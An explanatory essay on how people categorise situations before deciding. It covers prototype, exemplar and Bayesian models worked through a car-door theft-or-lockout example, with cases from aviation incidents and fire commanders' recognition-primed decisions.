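# Recognising what kind of situation one is in: event prototypes and categorisation as the first step of decisions

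## What it means to categorise a situation before deciding

Categorisation is the judgement that a new case belongs to a kind one already knows. People categorise both objects (this is a chair) and situations (this is a job interview, this is a robbery). Psychologists have studied it experimentally since at least the 1950s, at first mostly with objects and artificial patterns. Researchers on flight safety and decision making later borrowed their ideas, because someone who misjudges what kind of trouble he is in will often choose the wrong response, even if he carries it out well. The main question for the study of decisions is whether an agent settles what kind of situation it faces before choosing what to do.

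Around midnight, a woman looks out of her window and sees a man working at the door of a parked car with a strip of metal. He may be a thief, or he may own the car and have locked his keys inside. If he is a thief, she should ring the police and stay indoors. If he is the owner, she could lend him a torch or find him a locksmith's number, and calling the police would waste their time and might put him in some danger. A thief and an owner would make much the same movements, so she cannot yet tell which he is.

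### The terms, applied to the car door

The *situation* is everything the woman has to respond to: who is there, what is happening, where, and what is at stake (a car, a man's liberty, perhaps her own safety). The *event* is a narrower thing, a stretch of activity that an observer treats as one unit with a beginning and an end. Here it is the forcing of the door, from when the man stops beside the car until he gets in or gives up. Radvansky and Zacks (2011), in *Event Perception*, hold that a person's mental picture of an event contains people and objects, their properties and relations, and a place and time that connect them. The picture is partial and can include a blank where a person should be, which the observer may fill by inference. For example, a listener who hears that Bill is having a root canal infers that there is a dentist.

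A *cue* is an observable feature that helps to tell one kind of situation from another. Broken glass on the pavement is a cue, but darkness is a poor one because both kinds of midnight visit to a car happen in the dark. A *category*, such as car thefts, is a set of cases that someone treats as equivalent for some purpose. Clewley and Nixon (2019), in *Understanding Pilot Response to Flight Safety Events Using Categorisation Theory*, reserve the word "concept" for a person's knowledge of a category, such as what the woman knows about car thefts.

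She may compare the man with a *prototype*, a generalised best case that serves as a reference point, such as a stranger on a quiet street who breaks a window and drives off fast. No actual theft need have happened exactly that way. Or she may compare him with an *exemplar*, a particular past case, such as the night somebody took her neighbour's van. Psychologists argued for years over which of the two people use. Clewley and Nixon report that people are now thought to use both, with exemplars updating the prototype, though some of the dispute continues.

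*Typicality* is how good an example of its kind a case is, and researchers often measure it by asking people for ratings from 1 to 9. *Familiarity* is a person's estimate of how often she has met such cases. The two can easily differ. Someone who knows car theft only from films may have a firm idea of the typical theft but no familiarity with theft. A locksmith, on the other hand, has met hundreds of lockouts, including atypical ones.

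An *event schema* is stored knowledge of how a kind of event goes, including its roles, the order of its steps and its expected outcome. The schema for a car theft has a thief and an absent owner and ends with the car gone, while in the schema for a lockout the owner forces the door himself and ends up with his keys. Gerwien, Marberg and Nicolaisen (2024), in *What Are Events?*, describe two accounts of such roles. The mind may use a short list of abstract roles, such as an agent who acts and a patient that the action affects. Or each kind of event may have its own roles with typical occupants, so that a police officer fits the role of arrester better than a crook does. In abstract terms, the theft and the lockout are the same event, an agent opening a car with a tool. Only the specific roles distinguish them, and someone watching can't see those directly. Studies that Gerwien and colleagues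 review give some support to the second account. In these studies, a verb shown too briefly for people to notice still made the typical agents and instruments of that action easier to recognise.

### Why definitions gave way to degrees

In the older, classical view, a category is defined by features that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership, and every member belongs to the same degree. The law defines theft in roughly this way, as the dishonest taking of another person's property with the intention of keeping it.

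Clewley and Nixon describe two standard objections to this view. The first is that experts agree on the defining features of few concepts, if any. The second is that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others, reliably judging robins to be better examples of birds than penguins. The second objection is weaker than it looks because, as Clewley and Nixon mention, people give graded ratings even within formal categories such as numbers. Odd numbers have an exact definition, so a category can have both a definition and a ranking of better and worse members.

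In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) looked for the features that members of a category share. They took six everyday categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with 20 members each, and had 400 students list the attributes of individual items, with a minute and a half per item. Two judges then removed plain errors and added attributes that the students had obviously overlooked. Four of the categories had exactly one attribute that held for all 20 members, and the other two had none. Most of these universal attributes didn't distinguish the category from others. For example, "you eat it" is true of all fruit, but also of many other things. The members were linked by a large number of attributes that some of them shared with some others, a pattern the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had called a family resemblance. People rated members with more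 of these overlapping attributes as more typical.

Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher can always invent a defining feature. Their result concerns the features that ordinary people have available, which are the ones that matter for the woman at the window. The legal definition of theft may be correct, but it depends on consent and intention, and she can't see either from across a street. She has to work from features that tend to go with theft, each of which an innocent man might also display, so her judgement is a matter of degree even when the act either is or isn't theft.

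In a later chapter, *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch proposed two principles to explain why people have the categories they do. The first is cognitive economy. A system of categories should supply as much information as possible for as little effort as possible, so it should ignore differences that are irrelevant to the purpose at hand. The woman deciding whether to ring the police can therefore ignore the make of the car. The second principle is that the perceived world has structure, in that some attributes occur together more often than others. Wings, for example, go with feathers more often than with fur. If every combination of tool, manner and outcome were equally common on dark streets, classifying a case as a theft or a lockout wouldn't help her predict anything else about it.

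Rosch measures the usefulness of a single cue by its *cue validity*, the proportion of the cue's occurrences that fall in a given category. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 car doors are forced in a town in a year, 40 in thefts and 60 in lockouts. A broken window is found in 20 of the thefts and 2 of the lockouts, so its validity for theft is 20/22, or about 0.91. If all 100 cases happened in the dark, darkness has a validity for theft of 0.40, which is the same as the overall share of thefts, so it adds no information. On Rosch's account, prototypes are the members richest in valid cues. They have the most in common with other members of their own category and the least with members of neighbouring ones.

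Two of Eleanor Rosch's cautions are easily overlooked when her theory is applied in other fields. She meant her principles to explain which categories a culture ends up with, and she denied that they explain how a mind sorts a new case. She called "the prototype" a "convenient grammatical fiction" for judgements of how typical things are, which many different mental processes could produce. She also came to doubt some of her own data, because some of the attributes people listed made sense only to someone who already had the category. Nobody sees a "seat", for example, before seeing a chair. Situations have the same difficulty, probably worse, because the category a person already has in mind can shape the cues they notice. "He keeps looking over his shoulder" is a cue to theft, but a neighbour who took the man for the owner might describe the same movement as looking round for help.

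### From objects to situations

Cantor, Mischel and Schwartz (1982) extended the idea of prototypes from objects to situations. They studied 36 categories of situation, including parties, work and therapy sessions. The categories were divided into four families (social, cultural, stressful and ideological) and three levels of generality, such as being in a social situation, being at a party and being at a birthday party. The researchers collected free descriptions of the situations, timed how quickly people could picture each one, and gathered structured ratings. They listed the features that people agreed on for each category, treated that list as the category's prototype, and measured how similar two situations were by how much their lists overlapped.

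People shared orderly prototypes of situations and could retrieve them easily, and situations overlapped more with others in their own family than with those outside it. In their lists, people often characterised a situation by typical combinations of person and action, such as the sort of person they expected to find there doing what they expected that person to do. They also agreed about which personalities and behaviours suit which situations. The car door example fits these findings. Fairly or not, most people would interpret a strip of metal differently in the hands of a man in a locksmith's overalls than in the hands of a teenager with his hood up.

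Cantor and her colleagues suggested that such knowledge helps people plan and regulate what they do. This is plausible, but their methods do not test it. Their subjects were given the name of a situation and listed its features. The woman at the window knows some of the features and has to work out the name, which is harder, and a person could be good at the first task but poor at the second. Lists of features that people agree on also leave out whatever is peculiar to one person, such as the theft of the woman's own car last year.

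Another question is how specific the category should be. Rosch had found that people favour a middle, or "basic", level for objects, such as chair rather than furniture or kitchen chair. She also studied events, in what she called little more than a pilot study. Students in a seminar listed what they had done on given days. They wrote things like "making coffee" or "taking a shower", never the more specific "squeezing toothpaste onto the brush" or the broader "getting myself out of the house".

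Morris and Murphy (1990), in *Converging operations on a basic level in event taxonomies*, ran fuller experiments with nine families of events. When students listed the actions that make up an event, the most general terms yielded 4.6 actions on average, the middle terms 11.9 and the most specific 12.3, so nearly all the increase came between the general and middle terms. Crime, one of the nine families, followed this pattern with fewer actions, 1.8 for "crime", 5.0 for middle terms such as "assault" and 4.5 for specific terms such as "mugging". Students were also quickest to recognise an action as part of an event when the event had its middle-level name. Events differed from objects in how similar the middle categories were to one another. Pairs of stories from the same broad family but different middle categories were rated 4.85 out of 9 for similarity, whereas pictures of objects related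 in the same way had scored about 3 in earlier work. The members of a broad event family are therefore more alike than the members of "furniture", and the middle level is less distinct. Morris and Murphy conclude that events have a basic level, though a less sharp and less stable one than objects have.

The best level may depend on the decision someone has to make. If the woman categorises the situation only as "some sort of crime", she can predict very little about what the man will do next, but she may know enough to ring the police.

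### Three ways to fail

Categorisation can come too late, be wrong, or not happen at all. The woman may realise that she has watched a theft only when the car pulls away. She may mistake a thief for the owner, or the reverse. Or she may watch the whole thing without categorising it, and go back to bed.

Clewley and Nixon draw the same distinctions for airline crews. In June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying as AF447 crashed into the Atlantic after ice on its sensors had made its airspeed readings unreliable. At least thirteen other crews had met this kind of fault in similar aircraft. Four of them did not recognise the event, and two mistook it for a fault in the sensors that measure the wing's angle to the airflow. None connected it with the right procedure, which can help a crew only if they recognise the situation it is for.

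Delay is harder to define, because it depends on how much time the situation allows. Clewley and Nixon's example of good recognition is a crew who shut down a damaged engine 1 minute and 46 seconds after the first warning. On AF447, 4 minutes and 23 seconds passed between the first sign of trouble and the impact, so the same interval would have used up two fifths of that time.

### Does categorising come first?

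Clewley and Nixon make the strong general claim that categorisation drives behaviour, and that when it falters, so does the response. Their three case studies fit the claim and illustrate it well, but they are a poor test of it because Clewley and Nixon chose the incidents themselves and interpreted them from accident reports, already knowing the outcomes.

There is a rival picture, familiar from the theory of rational choice. On this picture the agent never decides what kind of situation it is in. It lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, works out how well each action would turn out in each state, and takes the action with the best average. Suppose the woman puts the chance that the man is a thief at 0.3, and values the outcomes like this (the figures are again invented):

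| | He is a thief | He is the owner | Average at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring the police | 10 | −4 | 0.2 |
| Go down and help | −10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Call out a question from the window | 4 | 3 | 3.3 |

The best choice is to call out a question, and it stays the best for any probability of theft between one in eight and a little over a half. But calling out is not the best action in either column, so a woman who had decided that he was the owner would go down and help, and one who had decided that he was a thief would ring the police. Weighing the probabilities lets her take her uncertainty into account when she acts, which she can no longer do once she commits to a category.

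Weighing takes effort. Ten yes-or-no facts about the scene already make 1,024 possible states, and nobody at a window goes through them all. Any list short enough to use will be a list of kinds, such as theft, lockout and perhaps repossession, and the weigher has to get those kinds from somewhere. The claim that categorising comes first therefore has two forms. The weak form says that an agent needs some candidate kinds before it can weigh anything, and the strong form says that it settles on one kind before it chooses. The weak form is hard to deny, but the strong form could turn out to be false.

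Hedged actions, such as calling out a question, could in principle settle the matter, since someone who has already concluded that she is seeing a theft or a lockout has no reason to choose them. But a defender of categories could reply that "something odd that I ought to check" may itself be a familiar kind of situation, in which people usually ask. To rule that out, an experimenter would first have to establish which categories a person holds, much as Cantor, Mischel and Schwartz did when they collected their lists, and then watch what she does.

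## How a new situation is compared with known kinds

Psychologists have several mathematical models of how people categorise a new case. In most of them, the person takes in some cues, gives each a weight, compares the result with something in memory, and decides which kind of case it is. The models differ mainly in what the memory contains, which could be a prototype of each kind, a set of exemplars, or an estimate of how often each cue turns up in each kind. The example of the man at the car door is simple enough to work through by hand in all of these models, using invented numbers.

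### Taking in the cues

Suppose the woman at the window notices four things: whether the man forces the lock, whether it is night, whether he looks around, and whether he answers calmly when she calls out. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, in that order. A man who forces a lock at night, looks around and gives no calm answer is then 1110. Suppose too that she remembers three thefts and three lockouts, all of them invented:

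| Remembered case | Forces lock | Night | Looks around | Answers calmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Theft | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Theft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lockout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lockout | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lockout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last man forced nothing. He stood by his car in daylight and waited for a locksmith.

Real memories are less complete than this table. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) point out that someone testing the idea that only colour matters may store very little about shape. Likewise, a woman who believes that thieves work at night may remember the hour of each case but little about how the men behaved.

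People may also need to learn to recognise the cues. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, gives the example of a child who first sees the letter M as an arrangement of lines and only later as a single thing. Similarly, a locksmith may see a particular tool in practised or unpractised hands where the woman sees a strip of metal. The formulas below all start from a ready-made list of cues, so they leave out a large part of the work.

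### Comparing with a best case

In a prototype model, the person compares the new case with a summary of each kind. The summary could hold the kind's most common features, its average values or its ideal features, according to *Prototype models of categorization* (2011). If it holds the most common features, the theft prototype is 1110, which matches one of the remembered thefts, and the lockout prototype is 1001.

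The evidence for theft is then a weighted sum:

E = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄

Each w is the weight of a cue. Each v is +1 if the cue's value in the new case matches only the theft prototype, −1 if it matches only the lockout prototype, and 0 if the two prototypes don't differ on that cue. The case is classified as theft if the total is positive and as lockout if it is negative.

Both prototypes include a forced lock, so that cue doesn't affect the score. If every weight is 1, the case 1110 scores +3. In the case 1111, a man does everything a typical thief does but answers calmly. This case scores 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, so it is still classified as theft. The classification changes only if the woman gives his calm answer more weight than the hour and the looking around combined.

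In this model a calm answer counts for the same amount whatever else is going on. Medin and Schaffer call such models "independent cue" models, a group that includes models that add up the cue validities Rosch described. The assumption of independence is convenient but doubtful for events. An observer learns very little from a man's calmness if he has a key in his hand, but a good deal if he has just broken a window.

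### Comparing with remembered cases

Medin and Schaffer proposed an exemplar model, which they called the context model. It has no summary of the kind at all. The person compares the new case with each remembered one, and the cues combine by multiplication:

similarity(x, y) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄

P(theft | x) = (sum of similarities to remembered thefts) ÷ (sum of similarities to all remembered cases)

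Each s is 1 where the two cases match on that cue, and a number between 0 and 1 where they differ. If every mismatch multiplies the similarity by 0.3, the two new cases come out like this:

| Remembered case | Similarity to 1110 | Similarity to 1111 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft 1110 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Theft 1100 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Theft 1010 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Lockout 1001 | 0.027 | 0.09 |
| Lockout 1101 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
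| Lockout 0001 | 0.0081 | 0.027 |
| Sum for thefts | 1.60 | 0.48 |
| Sum for lockouts | 0.125 | 0.417 |
| Probability of theft | 0.93 | 0.54 |

The calm answer lowers the probability of theft from near certainty to 0.54. Applying the same 0.3 rule to the two prototypes alone gives 1111 a probability of theft of 0.3/(0.3 + 0.09), or 0.77. The gap between 0.77 and 0.54 comes mostly from one memory, the lockout 1101, in which a calm man forced his own car door at night. It differs from the new case only in that he didn't look around. The lockout prototype doesn't reflect that case, because most of the remembered lockouts happened by day.

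Multiplication makes close matches count for much more than middling ones. If s is 0.3 for every mismatch, a remembered case with one mismatch and another with three together contribute 0.3 + 0.027 = 0.327. Two cases with two mismatches each together contribute only 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, although the total number of mismatches is the same. Multiplication also allows one difference to outweigh many similarities. In Medin and Schaffer's example, a shop mannequin resembles a person in many respects, yet nobody concludes that it is one. If s for being alive is close to 0, the product stays close to 0 however many other features match.

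The s values also reflect how much weight each cue gets. Attention to a cue lowers its s, so a mismatch on that cue reduces similarity more. In the six remembered cases, a calm answer happens to separate lockouts from thefts perfectly. If the woman has noticed this, and s for that cue falls to 0.1, the probability of theft for 1111 drops from 0.54 to 0.28. If she can't hear what he says, so that the cue plays no part, the probability rises to 0.79. Forgetting makes the cases harder to tell apart, which raises every s. With s at 0.6 for every cue, the probability of theft for even the clear case 1110 falls from 0.93 to 0.76.

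Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, sets out a generalised version of the context model, which can handle cues that vary by degree, such as how long the man looks around. It first places each case at a point in a space and measures the distance between points:

d(x, y) = (Σ |xₘ − yₘ|ʳ)^(1/r)

similarity(x, y) = e^(−d)

P(theft | x) = Σ N × similarity over thefts ÷ Σ N × similarity over all cases

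The sum in the first line runs over the cues m. When people can easily consider the cues separately, r is 1 and the distances add. When people perceive the cues as a whole, r is 2, which gives straight-line distance. N is how often the person has met each case. *Prototypes in the Mist* (Smith and Minda, 1998) uses a version with explicit attention weights wₘ, d = c Σ wₘ|xₘ − yₘ|, where c is general sensitivity to differences.

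The original model is a special case in which r is 1. Adding distances in the exponent is then the same as multiplying similarities, since e^(−(a+b)) = e^(−a) × e^(−b). A mismatch at a distance of 1.2 multiplies the similarity by e^(−1.2), or about 0.30, the figure in the table.

### From a number to a verdict

Medin and Schaffer assume that people's answers follow the ratio, so at a probability of 0.54, a person who met a hundred 1111 cases would call about 54 of them thefts. A person who always picks the nearer prototype would call all of them thefts.

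The same percentage could arise in two ways. The woman might weigh all six memories and end up unsure. Or the scene might remind her of just one, with a probability proportional to its similarity, and she might classify the scene as the same kind. For scene 1111, the theft 1110 and the lockout 1101 each have about a one in three chance of being that memory. If the scene reminded her of the lockout, she would feel no doubt. Medin and Schaffer allow for the possibility that judgements rest on the first case retrieved. So a good fit to the formula doesn't show whether people stay uncertain or commit to one kind before they act, and the earlier question of whether categorising comes first remains open.

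The formula also works poorly for strange cases. In case 0010, a man stands by a car in daylight, looks around, forces nothing and gives no calm answer. His similarities come to 0.417 for thefts and 0.125 for lockouts, so the probability of theft is 0.77. That probability is high even though he doesn't much resemble anything she remembers, because the formula divides the whole probability between theft and lockout, and he resembles the lockouts even less.

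The total of the similarities, before the division, is 1.73 for 1110, 0.90 for 1111 and only 0.54 for the man standing about. Nosofsky uses this total for a different judgement, whether one has met a thing before. A person who kept track of it could notice that even the best match is poor, and might suspect a new kind of situation.

### The Bayesian reading

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a kind K, given the cues x, as

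P(K | x) = P(K) × P(x | K) ÷ Σ P(K′) × P(x | K′)

The *prior*, P(K), is how common the kind is. The *likelihood*, P(x | K), is how often cases of that kind show these cues. The sum in the denominator runs over all the kinds under consideration.

The simplest way to get a likelihood is to treat the cues as independent within each kind and multiply their frequencies. None of the three remembered thieves answered calmly. A frequency of zero would make a calm thief impossible, which is too much to conclude from three cases. A common remedy is to add two imaginary cases to each kind, one with the cue and one without, which makes the frequency of calm thieves 1 in 5.

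| Cue | Frequency in thefts | Frequency in lockouts |
|---|---|---|
| Forces lock | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Night | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Looks around | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Answers calmly | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The likelihood of 1111 is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.0576 under theft and 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0384 under lockout. If the two kinds are equally common, the probability of theft is 0.60. In the invented town of the earlier example, where 40 in 100 forced doors were thefts, it is 0.50. How common a kind is matters most when the cues are nearly balanced, as they are here. For the clear case 1110, the same change of prior lowers the probability of theft only from 0.96 to 0.94.

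Bayes' rule is compatible with the other two models, because it requires a likelihood but doesn't dictate how to estimate it. Multiplying the frequencies of separate cues is an independent cue method, since the logarithms of the frequencies add up just as the weighted cues do in the prototype formula. One can also estimate the likelihood from whole remembered cases, by taking the average similarity of 1111 to the thefts and then to the lockouts. With the share of thefts in memory as the prior, Bayes' rule then gives 0.54, the same answer as the exemplar model. Nosofsky's N can also serve as the prior. If each remembered lockout counts for 3 and each theft for 2, to match how common each is in the town, the figure falls to 0.43.

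*Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* gives a formal proof of such a connection. In the psychologist John Anderson's Bayesian "rational model", a person groups similar cases into clusters and compares a new case with the clusters. When every cluster contains a single case, Anderson's model becomes the context model. When each kind has only one cluster, it is much more like a prototype model. A person could also have several clusters for one kind, such as one for thefts by breaking a window and another for thefts by trickery.

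### The experiments that separate the models

In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots. They made each pattern by randomly shifting the dots of a prototype, and they left the prototypes out of the training. As Lupyan recounts, people later classified the prototypes better than other new patterns and nearly as well as the patterns they had studied. This looked like good evidence that the participants had formed and stored an average of the patterns.

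Exemplar models can also explain two findings that seemed to favour prototypes. The first is that people classify a category's prototype well. An exemplar model predicts this because the prototype lies in the middle of its category and so closely resembles many of the studied patterns. The second is that people forget how to classify studied patterns faster than new ones. Medin and Schaffer showed that exemplars can produce this too. In one of their worked examples, they raise the similarity parameter s from 0.10 to 0.40 to represent forgetting. Predicted accuracy falls from 91% to 63% for a studied pattern, but only from 91% to 69% for a new one.

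To tell the models apart, an experimenter needs a case that is close to its category's prototype but also close to members of the other category. Medin and Schaffer included one in their second experiment, in which 32 volunteers sorted nine cards that varied in the colour, form, size and number of the shapes on them. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. The prototype of A is 1111. The card 1110 shares three features with it and 1010 shares only two, so on any additive model 1110 should be easier to learn, or at worst equally easy. But 1110 differs by one feature from two cards in B, while 1010 differs by one feature from two cards in A and none in B. With s at 0.3, the exemplar formula gives 1110 a 0.71 probability of going into A, and 1010 a probability of 0.85.

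People made an average of 4.9 errors while learning card 1110 and 3.3 while learning card 1010, as the exemplar model predicted. The competing theory predicted the opposite. However, 13 of the 32 volunteers never got through the pack without a mistake, and on a later test the difference between the two cards was not statistically reliable.

Nosofsky challenged a different argument for prototypes. Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth had taught people to sort club members into two clubs from descriptions of their age, education and marital status. People were most confident about which club the prototypical members belonged to, even though they had never seen those members. When asked which members they had seen before, they were most confident about the ones shown often. Other psychologists took this to mean that people store both the instances and something more abstract. Nosofsky reproduced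 both patterns with an exemplar model that has a single adjustable number. The model bases club ratings on a member's similarity to one club relative to the other, which is high for the prototypical members, and recognition ratings on total similarity, which is high for the frequent ones. The rank order of its predictions correlated 0.95 with that of people's club ratings and 0.94 with that of their recognition ratings. Matching a rank order is a lenient test, and Nosofsky advises caution because he fitted the model to averages over many people.

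Smith and Minda thought that the design of earlier experiments favoured exemplar models. Typical studies had about four items in each category, the categories were hard to tell apart, and researchers fitted their models only after long training. Someone who sees the same few items dozens of times may memorise each one without any sense of a category. Averaging over people also hides those who behave as the prototype model predicts. So Smith and Minda used larger and clearer categories, followed people as they learned, and fitted the models to each person separately.

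In the first of Smith and Minda's four experiments, 32 students sorted 14 six-letter nonsense words, such as "gafuzi" and "wysero", into two groups over 392 trials. Some students had categories in which every word shared at least four letters with its own group's prototype. Others had categories with an exception, a word that shared five letters with the other group's prototype. Across the experiments, the prototype model fitted better early in learning when categories were large and well separated, and its advantage shrank slowly. When categories were small and poorly separated, the exemplar model fitted better from early on.

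Supporters of exemplars did not accept that this required two kinds of memory. Nosofsky and Johansen, in *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, argue that a single exemplar system can explain a wide range of results that others had credited to prototypes or rules. Another weakness of dot-pattern tests is that people can keep learning while they take them. If a test contains many patterns near the prototype, people may store those as exemplars, and the test then helps create the advantage it was meant to measure. *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002) tracked how individuals sorted new items as they learned and found that people differed from one another, so a single model may not fit everyone.

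The dispute has not really ended, but Lupyan's 2026 overview describes current research as increasingly concerned with context, goals and people's theories about a category. The overview also covers problems that both accounts share. One is that an average is easy to compute for dots but not for birds, and a robin is a very typical bird but hardly an average one. More importantly, both accounts usually take the features for granted.

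Current evidence that people remember particular cases, or exemplars, is strong enough that a pure prototype model, which has no memory for them, looks wrong. The evidence that people also store a separate prototype is weaker, because an exemplar model can produce very similar results without one. In practice, the difference matters mostly when someone is judging an exception. A person who remembers one honest man forcing a car door at night has some protection against a confident mistake, which she would lose if she remembered only what a typical lockout looks like.

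### From dots and nonsense words to events

Smith and Minda's students got far more feedback when learning about words such as "gafuzi" than people get about car theft. A computer showed them each word 28 times, playing a whoop after each right answer and a buzz after each wrong one. The woman at the window may have seen two or three men forcing car doors in her life, and probably never found out which of them were thieves. The students also knew that every word belonged to one of two groups, but the woman can't assume there are only two possibilities for the man, who could be repossessing the car or working for the breakdown service.

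The laboratory results give mixed guidance on whether people judge unusual events by particular memories. Morris and Murphy found that neighbouring kinds of event are more alike than neighbouring kinds of object. In the laboratory, exemplars did best when categories had few cases and were poorly separated, so one might expect people to rely on them for unusual events. Clewley and Nixon also expect exemplars to matter most for categories with rare or very diverse members, where there may be no best case to store. But people in the laboratory had seen the few exemplars recently and many times. A pilot may face a rare fault many years after meeting a crude version of it once, briefly, in training. In the formula, the pilot's s has drifted towards 1, and the memory no longer discriminates well.

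Clewley and Nixon raise the possibility that for some events a pilot has neither a useful prototype nor any exemplar. Their case studies don't test one formula against another. To do that properly, an experimenter would need to know people's past cases in detail and have them judge new events for which a close exemplar and the prototype suggest different categories, as with the card 1110. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to carry over the general idea that people judge by similarity to what they know and that close matches count heavily, but much less safe to carry over the particular numbers or the conclusion about which account won.

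The cues to an event also arrive one after another, rather than all at once like the features on a card, and the observer can seek out more. The woman knows whether the man answers calmly only because she called out to him.

### What a list of features leaves out

Suppose a car alarm is sounding and a man is at the car door with a strip of metal. He may have set off the alarm by forcing the door. Or the alarm may have gone off first, and he may be the owner, who has come down without his keys to silence it. The two cases share the same features (an alarm, a man and a forced door) but differ in the order of events and in what caused what.

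Radvansky and Zacks point out that order matters a great deal to an event. Joe leaving the bank before the robber arrives is very different from Joe leaving afterwards. Timing can matter even when the participants and place are the same. A zookeeper and a tiger who have both been in the same room are in no danger from each other if they were there at different times. An observer can also treat acts hours apart as parts of one event when they are causally linked, such as one person setting a trip wire and another later walking into it.

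Adding features such as "the alarm sounded before he touched the door" can repair the list, but only for relations that someone has thought of in advance. Four actions can occur in 24 different orders, even without considering who did each of them to whom, and most of those differences don't matter. The hard part is knowing which relations to include, and the similarity formulas don't help with that.

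### Surface and structural similarity

Researchers who study analogy and *case-based reasoning* (solving a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one) distinguish two kinds of similarity between cases. Clewley and Nixon describe *surface similarity* as superficial resemblance and *structural similarity* as similarity in the deeper relations between the elements of a case.

Suppose a woman goes to a hotel's luggage room at noon, calmly tells the porter that she has lost her ticket, describes a grey suitcase, and leaves with it. The suitcase belongs to another guest. The four cues from the car door example are coded 0001 for her, because she forces no lock, comes by day, doesn't look around and answers calmly. The man who waited beside his car for a locksmith has the same code. The exemplar formula gives a probability of theft of 0.04.

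Yet this is a theft, and the relations show it:

| | Car theft | Car lockout | Hotel suitcase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes or opens the thing | A stranger | The owner | A stranger |
| Whose thing it is | An absent person's | His own | An absent person's |
| Has the owner agreed? | No | Yes | No |

To compare structures, a person pairs the people and objects in the new case (the target) with those in an old one (the source) and checks whether the same relations hold between them. The woman corresponds to the car thief, the suitcase to the car, and the guest at lunch to the car's sleeping owner. Every relation in the table holds in both cases. The hotel case doesn't match the lockout, because the man who opens the car in a lockout also owns it.

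This sort of matching would have saved the suitcase, but it is harder to do. Clewley and Nixon report that people carry over solutions more readily between problems that look alike on the surface, and that finding structural similarities takes more knowledge of the field. The porter also can't see who owns a suitcase, but he can ask a question that the owner could answer and a stranger probably couldn't, such as what is inside. A porter who has fallen for the trick once may start to treat a lost ticket as a warning, which gives him a surface cue for something he first had to work out.

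## How recognition leads to an action

A porter who recognises the lost-ticket trick still has to decide what to do. The psychologist Gary Klein thinks that experienced people seldom make such decisions by listing and comparing options. In his *recognition-primed decision* model, someone who recognises a situation usually thinks of a workable action at the same moment. If there is time, he checks the action by imagining it carried out, and then he goes ahead. The model comes from interviews with fire commanders in 1985, which Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco describe in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988).

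### What a match supplies

One of the commanders answered a call to a suspected fire in the basement of a four-storey block of flats. He saw no smoke at the front, so he went round the building and down into the basement, where flames were climbing the laundry chute. He judged it to be a fire in a vertical shaft that had only just started.

Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, list four things he got from this match. He had a plausible goal, to put the fire out before it got out of control. He knew the important cue was how far up the chute the fire had spread. He had an *expectancy* that his crew could get above the flames in time. And he had a typical action, sending men upstairs with hoses to hit the fire from above. He did not consider evacuating the building, because the fire seemed containable.

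An expectancy is useful partly because it can turn out wrong. In another of the 1985 cases, a firefighter led his men into a burning house and aimed a hose at what looked like the seat of the fire. The water didn't have the effect he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he reacted to a mismatch, because in an ordinary house fire the heat, the noise and the effect of the water go together. He could give the order without knowing what kind of fire he was in, once he saw that it wasn't the kind he had thought.

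People may also have some kinds of situation in mind before they see anything. A 1996 study of Australian football umpires and firefighters found that likely prototypes were active before the incident began. The commander at the block of flats fits this finding, since he suspected a rubbish fire while still on his way. Such a guess works like the prior in Bayes' rule. A good guess saves time, but the cues at the scene have to overcome a bad one.

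### Match, diagnosis and imagined action

Klein describes a simple form of the process and more complicated ones. In the simple form, the person recognises the situation and does the obvious thing, as the commander did when he sent hoses upstairs.

Sometimes the person has to work out what the situation is first. The commander's crews found that the fire had already climbed past them. He went back to the front of the building and saw smoke coming from under the eaves. He pictured how the fire must have run up the chute, hit the fourth-floor ceiling and spread along the corridor towards the front. It was now a fire that threatened the whole building rather than a fire in a shaft. He called for a second crew and switched his own men from firefighting to searching for residents. The front staircase, which hadn't mattered before, was now the main way out. The fire gutted the building, but everyone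 escaped. Most of the commander's effort went into the diagnosis, and once he had it, he again acted almost at once.

In other cases the situation is clear enough but the usual action may not work. One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a motorway overpass and was hanging over the metal supports of a road sign. Two of his men had climbed out and were holding her arms and legs. The standard harness fastens from the front, but she was lying face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his men. He thought fastening the harness from behind would strain her back. He then considered a rescue strap, which had the same drawbacks, and tried to think of a new way to use it that would be simple enough to explain to his crew. Finally he thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It goes on easily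 from behind and has only one buckle, so he sent for it, having taken less than a minute to decide.

He had considered four options one at a time, without comparing them. For each, he looked for a reason it would fail, and he stopped at the first one that seemed good enough. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*. It is fast, and the person always has an option ready if he suddenly has to act.

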